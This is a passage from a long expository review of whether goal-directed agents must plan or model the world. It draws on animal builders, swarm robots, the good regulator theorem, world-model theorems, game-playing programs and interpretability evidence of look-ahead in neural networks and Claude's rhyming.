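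Żurowski thought that the beavers built mainly for safety, and that they might use the sound to detect damage to a dam. On one forest brook, beavers at two sites ran out of winter food near their ponds and built more dams a few dozen metres downstream, where the new pools gave them access to fresh trees. This looks more like planning, but a rule such as "build where the water is too shallow to swim safely to food" could produce the same dams. Such a rule would also fit the observation in *Beaver*, a review of the animal's effects on streams and wetlands, that dams are mostly on small streams, normally less than 0.7 metres deep. The zoologist Donald Griffin went further. His book, as Publishers Weekly's *Animal Minds* summarises it, includes beavers cutting wood to fit a particular leak among its evidence for conscious thought in animals. Wilsson's results show that a beaver can build a good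 dam without tracking where the water goes, but they don't show that beavers never think ahead.

### Termites, and robots that copy them

Termite mounds are an even better example of building without an architect. *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* (Petersen, 2014) reports that African termites about a centimetre long build mounds up to five metres tall, with nobody in charge. They coordinate by stigmergy, with each insect responding to what others have already built. One termite drops soil, another carrying soil comes across it and adds more, and a pillar grows. More pillars appear about a body length away, and eventually an arched ceiling joins them.

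A termite colony can plug a fist-sized hole within a couple of hours, and some mounds have grown around living trees. Researchers know very little about how individual termites manage this. Some suspect that the mound is mostly a by-product of carrying wet soil out of the nest. If so, its height is a poor guide to how well termites achieve goals.

Termites also build only termite mounds. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a system meant to use the same style of work to build whatever structure a user specifies. A team of small climbing robots builds it out of foam bricks. Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) describes each robot's routine. The robot fetches a brick, finds the structure's first brick to use as a reference point, climbs up, follows fixed traffic rules,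 and leaves its brick at any empty place where the nearby bricks meet certain conditions. Then it climbs off and starts again. The robots don't send each other messages, and none of them has information about how far the work has progressed.

If this were all, TERMES would be a strong counterexample to the claim that retargetable systems have to plan. But much of the work happens before any robot moves. The robots can climb only one brick at a time, and they cannot fit a brick into a gap between two others. If they filled both ends of a row first, they could never finish the middle. A program called a compiler prevents this by turning the user's blueprint into a map of one-way paths, as Petersen explains:

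1. The compiler picks a place on the blueprint and assigns a direction of travel from there to the end of the row.
2. It checks whether the paths so far contain a loop, or a place that robots could only enter or only leave.
3. If they do, it goes back and tries another direction.
4. It stops when every path has a direction, or when it has run out of possibilities and must reject the blueprint.

The compiler is searching, and its checks are a simple model of what the robots will be able to do. This is a limited kind of planning, because the compiler accepts the first map that works instead of looking for the best one. People wrote the robots' rules, which stay the same for every structure, and Werfel proved in advance that robots following the rules and the map would never build themselves into a dead end. So the compiler and its designers did the planning, and the robots did not need to.

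Petersen also describes a version in which the robots do not follow a map of the whole structure. When a robot reaches the end of a straight path, it chooses at random between extending the path and turning a corner. This produces a branching network of paths, and if a rock blocks one branch, the others can still grow. But the user can only choose the kind of structure, not its exact layout.

Even with a map, robots take longer to build when they work from local information. If they choose at random at each of ten junctions along a path, only about one in 1,024 reaches the far end. A central controller that knew the whole structure could send them straight to the empty places. In a simulation with 341 bricks, robots without a controller finished half the structure in about twice the best possible time, and progress slowed after about 60%. When the structure has only a single path, a controller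 gives no advantage, because every robot passes every place.

### What people change without meaning to

Planners also cause large changes that were not their goal. Jones and colleagues see "no fundamental difference between human and non-human engineering" in how each works, and suggest that people do so much environmental harm mainly because of unintended consequences. Climate change is the largest example. People burn coal, oil and gas for heat, electricity and transport, and the carbon dioxide this releases is a waste product, as oxygen was for cyanobacteria.

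Engineers did plan the power stations and the engines, so planning helps to explain how people came to burn so much fuel. But that does not make the warming a chosen outcome, even now that people can predict it, because people can foresee a result without aiming at it. The size of the human effect on the Earth is therefore poor evidence of how well people can control it. Better evidence would be how closely they can hold the temperature to a level they have chosen.

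### Size, speed, novelty and retargetability

| Case | Size of effect | Speed | Response to something new | Switching to another goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | The whole atmosphere | Hundreds of millions of years | No correction towards any result | Never had a goal for the air |
| Natural selection | All living things | Many generations | Adapts after some variants fail | Possible if breeders do the selecting |
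| Beavers | Ponds, and wetlands that can last for centuries | About five feet of dam a day | A loudspeaker or silent pipe can fool them | People can misdirect them, but only to build |
| Termites | Mounds up to five metres tall | About a year to build, hours to repair | Repair holes and build around trees | No known way |
| TERMES robots | Small foam structures | Slower than under a central controller | Recover from some changes, but cannot remove a misplaced brick | A new blueprint |
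| Pong learner | One game | Many games of practice | Loses until it has relearned | New rewards and more practice |
| Human-caused warming | The whole planet | Decades to centuries | Nobody was steering | Was never the goal |

Planning does not explain how large an effect is. Waste caused both of the changes to the whole planet's air, and these changes became so large because enormous numbers of cells or engines kept producing the waste.

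Termites repair a hole in hours without planning, but their behaviour took evolution a very long time to produce. Planning helps an agent find a new solution quickly, though it is not needed to carry out an old one quickly. This is also why planning helps with novel problems. The beavers had no rule for a silent pipe because neither they nor their ancestors had ever encountered one. A person who understood where the water was going could have plugged the pipe at once.

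Planning is not strictly necessary even for retargetability, which looks like the clearest case for it. Breeders used selection to produce dogs that herd, hunt or guard long before anyone knew what a gene was. They did predict that puppies would take after their parents, but a machine that only bred from the best herders would also have produced herding dogs. Rewarding a Pong learner for losing likewise retargets it. In both cases, though, each new goal needs a new round of trials.

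So planning best explains how an agent can reach a new goal, or cope with a new situation, without a fresh round of trial and error. This ability matters more when failed trials do more harm. In Pong they are harmless, and a learner that plays a million games may end up as good as any planner. With a large dam, each failure could flood a town. Trial and error also needs some early success to build on. If a Pong learner never returns the ball, none of its attempts scores better than the others, so it has nothing to learn from. A planner with an accurate model could work out where to put the paddle before its first game.

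## Must an agent that reaches varied goals have a model of the world?

A beaver, which builds only dams, can build a good one without tracking where the water goes. An agent that reaches many different goals probably has to know more about what its actions do. Researchers have been trying to prove this since 1970, and recent theorems support a version of it. The theorems give less support to the idea that such an agent must plan, because an agent can have a model without using it to look ahead.

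### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) aims to show that nobody can control a complicated system well without modelling it. A regulator is whatever keeps a system's outcomes where they should be despite disturbances. In one example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the disturbances are variations in the bird's angle, the wind and the light, and a good outcome is a hit.

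The theorem uses a simpler test of success. The system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome (the average uncertainty about it, in bits). *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online post, gives an example with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. The usual outcome then occurs five times in six and another once in six, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to the usual outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

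The same reasoning works in general. A regulator that chooses at random between responses with different outcomes can always do better by sticking to one of them. If the responses all have the same outcome, choosing at random does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. They concluded that the theorem requires designers to make models, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But a fixed response to each state is much less than most people mean by a model. The online post points out that the response could be the same for every state, in which case watching the regulator would reveal nothing about the system. A steady outcome may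 also be bad. The post repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the exact state of the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) argues that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Even so, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, still accepts that the theorem establishes the need for internal models.

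Several people have tried to repair the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that are partly random. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* changes the conditions so that the regulator must build an internal model. Roughly, the regulator needs one when only a limited amount of information can pass from what it observes to what it does.

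Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, redefine what it means to have a model. Their theorem covers any agent that can, from some starting point, keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely. For each internal state of the agent, an observer lists the states the environment could be in while the agent is succeeding, and treats that list as the agent's beliefs. Virgo and colleagues prove that these lists always change as a reasonable person's beliefs would, in that the new list after each action and sensor reading includes every state that is still possible.

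An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator, even a doorstop, as having a model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with the evidence as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues do not accept Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model, because the model can be as trivial as the doorstop's.

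### Looking again instead of predicting

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model. For example, a taxi that can see the car in front may not need to predict where that car will be, because it can look again a moment later. Brooks proposed that agents could produce all intelligent behaviour by repeatedly sensing and acting in this way, without learning an explicit representation of the world.

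Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, grant that later work has largely supported Brooks, since developers have trained agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model. Working without one would be convenient if it always succeeded, because accurate models of real environments are hard to learn and an agent that relies on a model is limited by how good the model is.

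A taxi can brake safely by repeatedly checking the road and reacting to what it sees. But if the only bridge to the airport closes at eleven, a taxi that reacts only when it sees the closed bridge will be too late. A rule such as "leave early for the airport" would solve this, but other destinations would need other rules. The question is whether an agent could reach a great many goals, each requiring several steps, without knowing what its actions lead to.

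### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that reaches varied goals must have a model of the world. They represent the environment as a controlled Markov process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of at least two actions. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action, and it never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an estimate of all the transition probabilities with limited error.

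The simplest goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to go wrong, the robot should look for the engineer.

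The theorem assumes only that the agent performs well, however it works internally. The agent's failure rate is δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 54% of the time on a goal that the best agent reaches 60% of the time.

The proof treats goals with two alternatives as bets. Suppose an observer wants to find out how often a certain turning is clear of traffic, and gives a taxi the goal of taking that turning ten times. The taxi can succeed in either of two ways:

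- It signals left at the start, and then finds the turning clear at most six times.
- It signals right at the start, and then finds the turning clear more than six times.

The taxi cannot affect the traffic, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative. If the turning is clear 70% of the time, the probability that it will be clear more than six times is 0.65, and a perfect taxi signals right. When the observer raises the threshold from six to seven, the probability of exceeding it drops to 0.38, and the taxi signals left. The observer can work out from this switch that the turning is clear between about 65% and 74% of the time. The taxi doesn't have to make the ten trips, because its first signal shows which alternative it has chosen.

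An imperfect taxi may switch at the wrong threshold. But if δ is 0.1, it can choose the less likely alternative only when that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other, so the switch still cannot be far from the right place. By repeating the procedure for every transition, the observer can reconstruct a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that the error for each probability is limited:

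error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a transition has probability P = 0.5 and the agent achieves 90% of the best agent's success rate, so that δ = 0.1. At depth 11, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 9), or about 0.24, so the estimate shows little more than that the transition is neither very rare nor nearly certain. At depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 90), or about 0.07. Deeper goals can also make up for poor performance. If an agent has only a tenth of the best agent's success rate, so that δ = 0.9, but keeps up that rate to depth 901, the error is again at most about 0.07.

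Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the limit at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition.

At depth 1, the formula divides by zero and so sets no limit. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about agents whose only goals must be reached at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its behaviour shows nothing about how large any transition probability is. If turning left is more likely than turning right to reach the ring road, the taxi should turn left whether the two probabilities are 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. It only has to know which action is better. Brooks's view therefore remains tenable for immediate goals, and the need for a model comes from goals with several steps.

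Richens and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why animals evolved models. An animal that could die in a failed attempt cannot practise each new task and has to succeed the first time. This is speculation, but it fits the earlier point that trial and error works badly when errors have serious consequences.

### How much the theorem assumes

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

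| Steps of experience | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Average error, goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

The agents' experience made more difference than the depth of the goals, probably because deeper goals reveal more exactly what an agent has learned but cannot correct what it has learned wrongly. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the average error was still low. The method therefore seems to work for less reliable agents than the theorem covers.

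But these agents were planners, and each one built a model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent designed to have one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model also has one.

The bets are also strange goals, since no passenger asks a taxi to find a turning clear at most six times out of ten. An agent might be excellent at ordinary trips but bad at these bets, in which case the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of n such goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too.

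*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler bets. "Clear at most six times out of ten" covers 848 different sequences of clear and blocked trips, whereas each alternative in Cifuentes's version is a single streak. For example, the taxi can bet that the turning will be clear on the next visit or that it will be blocked on the next three. An optimal taxi bets on the clear visit if P is greater than (1 − P)³, which is true when P is above about 0.32. Varying the lengths of the streaks narrows the estimate further. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n ÷ n, faster than in the original theorem.

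Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that rate, the observer can look at which alternative the agent chooses more often. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

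As he points out, his extension of the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A taxi with no sensors could drive at random, and since the bets have no deadline, it would eventually take the turning ten times. Only its first signal matters, and choosing that signal depends on knowing how often the turning is clear. The taxi could therefore reach its goal without finding out that it had.

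If the goals instead concerned what the taxi observes, a blind taxi would not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the result false. The bets therefore test an agent's knowledge of the probabilities more than its ability to get around. It is unclear how a blind taxi could have learned those probabilities, so the theorem may apply to few real agents with such limited senses.

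### Accurate in places

A more serious doubt is whether any real agent can keep its failure rate low on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. One way this can happen is that small disadvantages multiply. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to reach each sub-goal is only 37% as likely to reach 100 of them in a row, and less than 1% as likely to reach 500. Choosing a larger n therefore can't make the original theorem's limit as small as we like, because the agent stops meeting the theorem's condition.

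Lu and colleagues examine one transition at a time instead. They construct goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on these goals, they certify the transition, and the error in its estimated probability is limited:

error ≤ 1 ÷ (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.08 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101, compared with 0.24 and 0.07 from the original theorem. But the second term does not shrink as the goals get deeper, so the limit never falls below about 0.03 in this example. The certifier must also already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method suits simulators and other test environments.

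In one experiment, an agent learned a 625-cell maze from random walks, and Lu and colleagues certified some of its transitions. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. It used the same search method in both tasks, so the difference probably came from its model. An agent like this has power over some parts of its environment and little over others, and better search would not help much in the parts it has modelled wrongly.

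When an agent performs badly, its behaviour reveals little about what it knows. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps failing at a set of goals, an observer can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, a taxi driver who goes the long way round looks sensible to anyone who assumes that the bridge is closed. The driver may have a wrong map, or may have a correct map and plan badly.

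### Having a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. If the grid agent's lookup table covered enough goals, an observer could redraw the map from it, so the table would contain a model in the theorem's sense. Yet the agent would only look up moves, without predicting anything or comparing routes. Whoever wrote the table may have planned, but enough trial and error could in principle have filled it without any planning.

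Such a table would be too large to write. The small test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, which make 100 state-action pairs. Each ordered list of ten pairs is a different goal, so there are 100^10, or 10^20, such goals. An agent that handles any of them must work out its actions from something much smaller than a list of answers.

This is a better argument for planning than the theorem is, but it is not conclusive, because a neural network might learn a compact procedure that turns a situation and a goal directly into an action. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside some networks trained without an explicit model, but a network could also have learned shortcuts that work without comparing possible futures.

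*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes three uses for knowledge of the world. An agent can plan with it when making a decision, developers can use it to generate simulated experience for training a policy, or a policy can use it to act directly. Only the first requires the agent to plan when it acts.

The theorem therefore supports the claim that an agent needs knowledge of its environment to have power over it. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalise is limited by its ability to learn how the world works. Where the dynamics are too complicated to learn in advance, an agent has to learn as it goes. It can learn only as fast as the environment responds, and better search cannot make up for this limit.

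We have more reason to expect planning when the environment changes, as with the wall added to the grid. The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns new goals in an environment whose probabilities stay the same. In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model that includes what causes what. Suppose that a bridge's warning lights and its barrier always operate together. A taxi can reach every destination without knowing whether the lights control the barrier. But if somebody disconnects the lights, the taxi needs to know whether they control the barrier to predict whether it will still come down.

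Even an agent with a causal model still has to use it to choose different actions. A planner can do this by searching again, but the theorems do not rule out other methods.

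## How much does looking ahead add to what AI systems can do?

The theorems on world models leave open whether an agent that has a model uses it to look ahead. Game-playing programs allow a more direct test, because researchers can switch off the search in many of them. The same program can then play with and without planning, using the same knowledge of the game.

### A search guided by a neural network

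DeepMind (2017), an AI company, announced AlphaGo Zero as a program that had learned the board game Go from scratch by playing against itself. The program is now history, but it still offers one of the cleanest comparisons. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network that takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, which works as a first guess about what to play, and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both:

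1. Start from the current position and pick the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average estimate of the positions the search has already reached through that move. The other is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. Do the same from the resulting position, for each player in turn, until the path reaches a position that the search has not looked at before.
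3. Run the network on that position to get an estimate of who will win and a first guess about the next move.
4. Use the estimate to update the average for every move on the path.
5. Repeat, and then play a move that the search has tried often.

The bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If the search has tried a move with a probability of 60% 11 times, the bonus is proportional to 0.6 ÷ 12, or 0.05. An untried move with a probability of 10% has a bonus proportional to 0.1, so the search will soon try it unless the first move's results are clearly good. In training, AlphaGo Zero repeated these steps 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search didn't have to follow any path to the end of the game, because the network could estimate the winner from wherever the path stopped.

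Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. With five seconds to search for each move, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. Without search, when it simply played the move its network rated most probable, its rating was 3,055. By the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 210,000. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody played that many games, but the version with search would almost always win.

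The network was still strong on its own. Its rating was just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

The comparison also leaves out much of what planning contributed, because the network had already learned from earlier searches by the time the search was switched off. AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of the 29 million games it played in training. Its developers repeatedly adjusted the network to better match the moves the search chose and to better predict the results of the games. Each improvement to the network also improved the search, which then produced better moves for the network to learn from.

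*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison of chess programs. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, was rated 1,777 when it played the move its network ranked first and 2,470 when it searched with 400 repetitions per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, was rated 2,292 without search and 2,858 with it. The versions without search would score about 2% and 4% against the versions with it, counting a draw as half a win. These gaps are much smaller than the one in Go, but the programs also searched by different amounts, so the figures do not show that planning matters less in chess.

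A single step of look-ahead closes about a third of the gap for AlphaZero and a fifth for Leela. Ruoss and colleagues also had both programs choose moves using only the network's estimate of who will win, which requires trying each legal move and scoring the position it leads to. This raised AlphaZero's rating to 1,992 and Leela's to 2,418.

### When a deep search is wrong

A search has to stop somewhere, and the program then has to evaluate the positions it has reached. If those evaluations are all wrong in the same way, searching deeper may not help.

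An undated online post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, describes a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces that cannot do anything. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game, so the game is obviously a draw. But the chess program Stockfish judges that White is winning. It changes its assessment only when its search gets close to the point where the fifty-move rule applies. (The rule makes the game a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.)

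If each player had only two sensible moves per turn, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences of fifty moves by each side, although many would lead to the same positions. A person can see without searching any of them that White's pieces have no way through, however long the game goes on.

A commenter on the post thought that a version of Stockfish could recognise such positions without much difficulty. But every change to the program has to pass testing in games, and these positions are so rare that the developers have not found the extra complexity worthwhile. The weakness therefore has little effect on Stockfish's power over ordinary games. In most real situations, though, nobody can run thousands of tests to find out how rare a planner's weaknesses are.

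### Planning to learn and planning to act

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own world model instead of starting with the rules. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests MuZero on eight tasks with different parts of its planning switched off. The tasks include Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, games like Pac-Man, and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

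| When the agent looked more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Never | 46.7 |
| Only to choose its actions during training | 66.7 |
| Only to work out what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both of these, and at run time | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. Planning at run time made a large difference in only two tasks, Go and swinging a jointed pendulum upright. Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go.

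More planning sometimes lowered performance. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with 625 repetitions per move, far more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because small errors in the learned model added up. Performance also collapsed when the search considered all moves evenly, without using the network's first guesses, even with a perfect simulator of the game. The network's estimates were probably least accurate for moves it would rarely make, and this kind of search looks at many such moves.

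Planning doesn't always help much in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. More searching with the learned model improved results very slightly up to a point, then made them worse. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes would have done. With the simulator, they could predict the result of each move exactly, but they still judged which positions were promising by what they had learned from the old mazes. An accurate model is therefore not enough if the planner also relies on judgement that doesn't carry over to new situations.

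If planning can happen either in training or at run time, developers can trade one for the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards of up to nine by nine and varied how much the agents searched when they played. With each tenfold increase in computing during training, agents could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much computing at run time.

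For example, a developer could cut the search from 450 positions per move to 30 by training with ten times as much computing. The extra training uses nine times as much computing as the original training, and the smaller search uses 14/15 less computing than before. The change therefore reduces total computing if the program would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times as much computing on search as on the original training. This makes sense for a program that will play millions of games, but not for one that will face a single difficult position.

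Jones was surprised that computation during training and at run time could be exchanged so easily, because he had expected the same amount of computation to achieve much more at run time. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

The figures from Hamrick and colleagues and from Jones also describe earlier AI systems, which were small and played games with fixed rules. The same trade-off between training and looking ahead may not hold for today's language models.

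### A chess player without a search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how closely a neural network can reproduce the results of a search. They took the positions from 10 million human chess games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching for 50 milliseconds each time. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer more than 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the estimates without searching. To play, the program gets a prediction for each legal move and picks the move with the highest one.

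The largest network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. It could not have achieved this by memorising the answers, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. It also reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people.

However, the network was weaker than Stockfish, the program that produced its training data. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at the setting used to produce that data. At that gap, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. Its rating against other programs was about 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may be better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes, and that people often resign lost positions that a program would play on.

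It matters whether opponents play on in lost positions, because the network was bad at finishing games it had already won. If many moves all lead to a certain win, it gives them about the same score. The program might start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and keep switching until it no longer had a win. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by using Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead, whenever the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning. So even this program got some help from search in positions where it had to stick to a plan.

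This experiment shows that an agent can play very well without explicit search at run time. The agent still depended on planning, because Stockfish did an enormous amount of it to produce the training data. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than Stockfish. Building a stronger player would first require a better source of evaluations.

### Look-ahead inside a network

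A program with no separate search may still look ahead inside its network. The network processes a position in many layers, and the early layers could compute a future move that the later layers use to choose the current one.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network looks ahead. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player wins with the third move. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the third move when it chooses the first.

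Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original run, to see how much the network's choice depended on that square. Replacing the activity for the square where the third move would end reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing it for squares with no such role had much smaller effects.

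They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the strength of this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, was enough to lower a probability from 50% to below 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

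Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play, and planning requires comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers alternative lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies a lot between positions.

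A chess network can find the right move internally and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network chose the right move at an intermediate layer but a different one at the end. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to counter this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

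In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have chosen the correct one. This may be one reason explicit search still improves a network that already looks ahead.

Leela's network learned from a search, so it might have acquired look-ahead by copying that search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no search to copy and no explicit world model. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so careless moves can make a puzzle impossible to solve.

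Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity for each square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The agent seemed to build the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and it sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the agent was made to wait five steps before its first move.

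They then edited the routes. In puzzles designed with a short path and a long one, they added activity that represented the long path. The agent took the long path up to 98.8% of the time, compared with about 28% when they added random activity of similar strength to the same layer. The routes therefore guided the agent's behaviour and were not just a by-product of it.

This is good evidence that trial and error can produce a planner, at least when agents that don't plan do badly at the task. It also shows that the lack of a planning module is weak evidence that an agent can't plan, since anyone who looked only at the Sokoban agent's design would have concluded that it couldn't. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

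### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, found evidence that Claude looks ahead when it writes rhymes. The researchers studied a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude completed with a line ending in "rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Claude had begun to consider words that rhyme with "grab it" by the break between the two lines, and it then wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it was writing word by word without much forethought.

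*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word before reaching it and that representation affects the words leading up to it. A model that picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line is improvising.

Anthropic's evidence meets both conditions, at least for some poems. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the original experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suppressed the internal activity for "rabbit" and a second candidate, "habit", and added activity for a different word. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding activity for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But they found signs of a chosen word in only about half of the poems. Their tools may have missed some cases, or the model may not always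 plan.

Jacopin tried a similar experiment on four much smaller open models and found no sign of planning at the line break. When he added activity for a new word there, that word nearly always became the first word of the next line, and the rhyme at the end did not change. He does not regard this as a refutation, because the models were small and the different method he had to use to find the relevant activity could have missed a plan.

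Model size may explain part of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested several families of open models, and only the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models gave a clear signal at the line break. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models, including some of the smallest. It looks for the family of rhymes that a line will end in, which is a less demanding test than looking for a particular word. Small models may therefore plan the type of rhyme without planning the exact word.

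Planning one line of verse shows that a model can look ahead while producing text one token at a time, but not that it can work out a long series of actions.

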